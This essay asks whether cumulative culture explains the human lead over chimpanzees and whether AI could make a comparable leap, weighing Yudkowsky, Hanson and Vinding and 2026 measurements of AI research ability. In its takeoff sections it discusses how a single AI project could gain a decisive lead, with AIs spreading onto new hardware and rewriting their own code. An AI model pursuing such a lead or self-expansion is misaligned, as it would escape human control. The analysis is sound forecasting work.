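The date when culture began to accumulate also matters. Herrmann and colleagues think *Homo erectus* probably still lacked the crucial social skills one to two million years ago. Their reasons are that its brain grew during childhood more like a chimpanzee's, and that there are few signs of elaborate cultural differences between groups. If they are right, Henrich's starting date of well over a million years ago may be too early, and something other than cumulative culture, perhaps better individual problem solving, must have made the earlier growth in brain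 size worthwhile.

Hanson's side can also answer that evolution may have favored bigger brains because they helped people learn from others, rather than invent. A mind that is good at absorbing knowledge isn't necessarily good at finding ways to improve itself. Henrich cites evidence that children readily work out how a tool functions while learning from another person, but not when they see the same thing happen without a person involved. This suggests to him that human mechanical reasoning evolved for using and improving tools that culture supplied. Heyes raises the possibility that complex thinking is a result of cultural selection rather than what started culture. In that case, some of what looks like a better brain may be learned mental habits.

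Absorbing and inventing may not be so separate. Henrich himself suggests that learning from others gave people far more examples to generalise from, and that this favoured brains capable of more abstract thought, which would also help with inventing. The most innovative primates are apes, capuchins and macaques, and The Conversation's *These amazing creative animals show why humans are the most innovative species* notes that these also have the largest brains and the most complex forms of learning. This correlation can't show which ability selection favoured.

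*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested the link more directly. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. If selection for social learning also improves individual learning, Sumatrans should be better at solving problems alone. Forss and colleagues compared the two species in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better. The Sumatrans were also more cautious and explored less roughly, which may account for part of the difference, and a comparison of two species can't rule out other causes. Still, the result is some evidence that selection for social learning can also improve individual problem solving.

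## Whether the gain from culture could happen again with AI

Even if cumulative culture explains most of the human lead over chimpanzees, AI might still make a leap of the same size if something comparable to culture lies ahead of it. That is less likely if culture was a large one-time gain from crossing a threshold that nobody can cross again. Yudkowsky himself raised this possibility in the 2013 paper and argued for and against it.

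He first concedes that there are many more humans than chimpanzees and that humans communicate much better. The more of the moon landing these two facts explain, the less is left for better brains to explain. One reply is that knowledge accumulates only among minds that can use it. Even if a device copied skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra. But no human brain mastered electricity alone either. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking across populations and centuries. If no further invention like speech or writing exists, better brains or algorithms may never again bring as large a gain.

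Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just become able to share knowledge. People can describe a skill, but they can't transfer it in full. AIs could copy themselves and transfer thoughts directly, which he compares to having thousands of telepathic Einsteins. They may therefore gain much more from sharing knowledge than humans have so far. But the first small amount of sharing may have brought a larger gain than all further sharing would.

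### A model of shared labour

To show how that could happen, Yudkowsky imagines a constant population of 100 million whose achievements depend on the largest amount of thinking its members can combine. He gives no figures for output, but if one person's labour counts as 1 and people combine a share s of everyone's labour, the largest pool is s × 100,000,000, or 1 if nobody shares anything.

| Share combined | Largest pool of labour | Increase over the row above |
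|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times |
| 100% | 100,000,000 | 100 times |

A thousand people who share 1% have a pool of 10, which is larger than that of 100 million people who share nothing. A thousand who share everything have a pool of 1,000, which is far smaller than that of 100 million who share 1%. On these assumptions, a small group of AIs wouldn't overtake humanity just by communicating perfectly.

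The millionfold increase depends on a starting share of exactly zero, but Hanson himself points out that chimpanzees have some culture. If the starting share was 0.01%, the pool was already 10,000, and reaching 1% multiplied it by only 100, the same factor as going from 1% to full sharing.

The fixed population is a poor assumption for AI, because anyone with enough hardware can run more copies of a program. A million AIs that shared everything, each as able and as fast as a human, would match the 100 million humans. A billion would have a pool a thousand times larger. The model also leaves out individual ability. If it were included, doubling everyone's ability would presumably double output at any level of sharing. The model therefore gives no reason to think that better minds stop helping once culture exists.

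Even a hundredfold increase would be enormous. It is between six and seven doublings, which would take about a century at the fifteen-year doubling time Hanson gives for the industrial era.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the first step is always worth the most. He notes that the model would fit a nuclear pile badly, since impurities in the uranium absorb neutrons. In an invented parallel, each idea would lead to 1.2 new ones if none were lost. If poor communication loses 20% of the new ideas, each idea leads to 0.96 new ones and progress dies out, but if it loses 10%, each leads to 1.08 and progress compounds. A modest improvement in sharing ideas could therefore matter more than all the earlier improvements.

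His historical example is the printing press. If speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit of sharing, it is odd that the press and the Industrial Revolution seem to have brought even larger returns. The example is loose, since about three centuries separate the two and much else changed in between. But a one-time gain is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's own history, in which he traces all three lasting rises in growth mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of the 2016 conversation, he thinks new ways for experts to communicate, such as scientific societies, did more to cause the Industrial Revolution than the steam engine did.

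### Whether more thresholds lie ahead

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) argues that the human lead can't be repeated. Humans went from no symbolic language to an advanced one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences. Once physicists can predict the motion of the planets very accurately, a better mind can improve the predictions only slightly. Similarly, biologists who already have the theory of evolution can refine it but can't repeat the leap from having no such theory.

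Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in his paper seven years earlier. He writes that every gain in a sense happens only once, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but that new gains have kept coming, and he sees no reason for them to stop at any particular point. He accepts that hominids crossed some thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over one, and doubts even more that no other thresholds remain. An AI might be able to expand onto new hardware, rewrite its own source code and carry out very long chains of reasoning without error, none of which humans can do. That is a good reason to expect further gains, though it doesn't show that any of them would be as large as the gain from culture.

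Vinding's account of history also weakens his conclusion. He says that the great leaps in language and technology came over the thousands of years between early humans and today's humans, and that they have continued to accelerate in recent centuries. He doesn't show that this long period of progress is nearly over. He dismisses later improvements as "merely quantitative", but much of the growth in human power since the start of farming was quantitative too.

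Vinding has evidence from one field, chess, that people may be near the limit of possible skill. On the Elo scale, which predicts the results of games from players' ratings, a beginner starts at around 300. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would reach about 3600. By those estimates, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But chess has fixed rules that limit how well anyone can play, and Vinding agrees that it is only one example. Nobody knows whether scientific research has a comparable limit, or how far humans are from it if it does.

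Humans might also have crossed a threshold of generality, past which a mind can understand anything. They can grasp some concepts that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument from communication, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. An immortal person with endless paper could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

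Hanson puts more weight on human generality. In a passage that Vinding quotes, he argues that people understand enough about minds in general to understand much about minds far more capable than their own. He may be right, but people could understand roughly how a more capable mind works and still be unable to keep up with it.

### Local and global takeoff

Vinding mainly disputes the idea of a local takeoff, which would happen inside a single project. If humans became powerful through exchanges between many brains, Vinding argues, a better design for one machine wouldn't produce a comparable lead by itself. This is a better argument than the one about zero-to-one steps, because it doesn't require progress to slow down. It is compatible with a global takeoff.

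Yudkowsky uses human evolution to reach the opposite conclusion. He explains that even if knowledge compounds, the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, since China could cheaply import knowledge others had produced. Hominids did keep pulling away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to the chimpanzee gene pool. This contrast still holds if the hominids' advantage came from culture, because chimpanzees couldn't absorb human culture either.

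Hanson agrees that early humans gained a decisive advantage. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he thinks this happened because other groups had difficulty copying an innovation or trading with the innovators. Farming and industry later gave their pioneers a large advantage but not a decisive one. For example, Europeans were better at innovating than others during the Industrial Revolution, but they still needed to trade, so their innovations spread. Hanson expects the same among AI projects, and between AIs and humans. He thinks one AI could dominate only if it didn't need to trade or cooperate with anyone, which he considers unlikely.

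In the same conversation, he conceded that a large community of AIs might advance faster through something like cultural evolution, if its members could diversify and communicate. He added that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily. In such a community, each AI would learn most of what it knows from others. An AI that cut itself off would lose access to their discoveries, and one that stayed connected would help its rivals keep up. Growth could therefore be very fast without any single AI getting far ahead of the rest.

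How large a lead becomes depends on how long others take to copy it, relative to the pace of growth. Yudkowsky imagines a project that is seven days ahead of its nearest competitor. If abilities double every fifteen years, the leader is less than 0.1% ahead. If they double every month, which is at the fast end of a forecast for the world economy that Hanson made in 1998, it is about 18% ahead. If they double every day, it is 128 times as capable. Yudkowsky expects a local takeoff mostly because he thinks the returns on cognitive reinvestment will be so high that even a short delay in copying becomes decisive. He was also impressed by how incompatible different AI designs were, though he admits that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. That example and Hanson's arguments made him take the global scenario more seriously.

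A community of AIs could exist within a single company, which might run a million copies of its model and let them share discoveries that no outsider sees. The growth would come from something like culture, but the takeoff would still be local. The cultural explanation is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a single isolated mind would take over than to doubt that a single project would.

A global takeoff could also leave humans out. AIs might trade new algorithms with each other but couldn't install them in human brains. Yudkowsky compares humans in this situation to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Hanson is more hopeful and expects humans and AIs to keep trading, but that depends on humans still having something that AIs want.

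### What AI models inherit

Today's language models start with cultural knowledge that humans took thousands of years to build up. They get it in pretraining, the first stage of their training, when they learn to predict text, much of it written by people. Copies of a model share everything it learned in training. What one copy works out later, during a task, reaches the others only if that copy or the model's developers pass it on, for instance in written notes or by training a new version.

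Researchers can also give an old AI design a newer body of knowledge, an experiment nobody can run on hominids. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of publicly available model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Human brains and culture, by contrast, each contribute much less without the other.

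This suggests that AI has gained a great deal from better use of human culture. But all the collections came from the web, so the experiment compares only better and worse selections of culture and doesn't test what happens without it. Patel and Han also caution that careful selection may matter less for large models, and that new designs may have been valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

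Absorbing existing human writing may itself be a one-time gain. Patel and Han point out that developers can improve a fixed set of data only so far, and that pretraining could stall if AI-generated text turns out to be a poor substitute, though they have no particular reason to expect this. If pretraining did stall, further progress would depend more on what AIs can discover for themselves.

### Measured returns in 2026

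Some recent studies measure how good AI has become at AI research. They address the gains from better minds more directly than fossils do, because they test artificial minds that already have access to human culture. However, they can't show why humans advanced further than chimpanzees.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. They gave each model eight open-ended research problems and up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. The model decided what to try and what to conclude, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. They also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempts to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). From December 2025, the efficiency of the best models doubled about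 every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

Models' final results improved much more slowly than the speed at which they reached a given result. Measured by the quality of the final solution, the best models' performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Both speed and final quality matter for self-improvement. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of a runaway driven by better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the results carry over to research at leading companies. But the tasks had quick feedback and were easy to check, unlike much real research.

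Other tests are less favourable. The research group Epoch AI gives models the kind of work its own staff do, such as planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met that standard. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

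Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a similar weakness on a larger scale. They gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared over 90,000 research proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but fell well short on specific ideas. This method counts a good idea as a failure if no human pursued it, so it may understate the models' originality. The finding, like Epoch's results, fits the suggestion that a mind can be very good at absorbing culture but less good at adding to it. *TasteVal* suggests that the gap may be smaller where a model can run experiments and learn from the results.

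Whether this amounts to self-improvement depends on a feedback loop that Davidson (2026) describes in *Updates from METR report*. Better models must do more research, the extra research must increase total progress even if computing power stays the same, and that progress must produce better models. METR, which evaluates AI, had found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Because growth in the computing power used for training hadn't sped up, Davidson takes this finding as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing. But a shortage of computing for experiments could limit progress later, and he concludes that the evidence "could still go either way".

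The figure for pretraining loss is more dramatic. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. AI may have contributed to this, but the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research at once. If so, the faster fall is largely the delayed effect of that research.

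The timing of speed-ups at different companies also bears on whether a takeoff would be local. In late 2026, nostalgebraist compared how quickly the companies' models were improving on an index of many benchmarks (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both gained from the same kind of training and that Anthropic adopted it later. OpenAI led for a while and Anthropic then caught up, much as Hanson would expect. But catching up took about a year, and if abilities were doubling every month, a year's delay would leave the follower behind by a factor of about 4,000.
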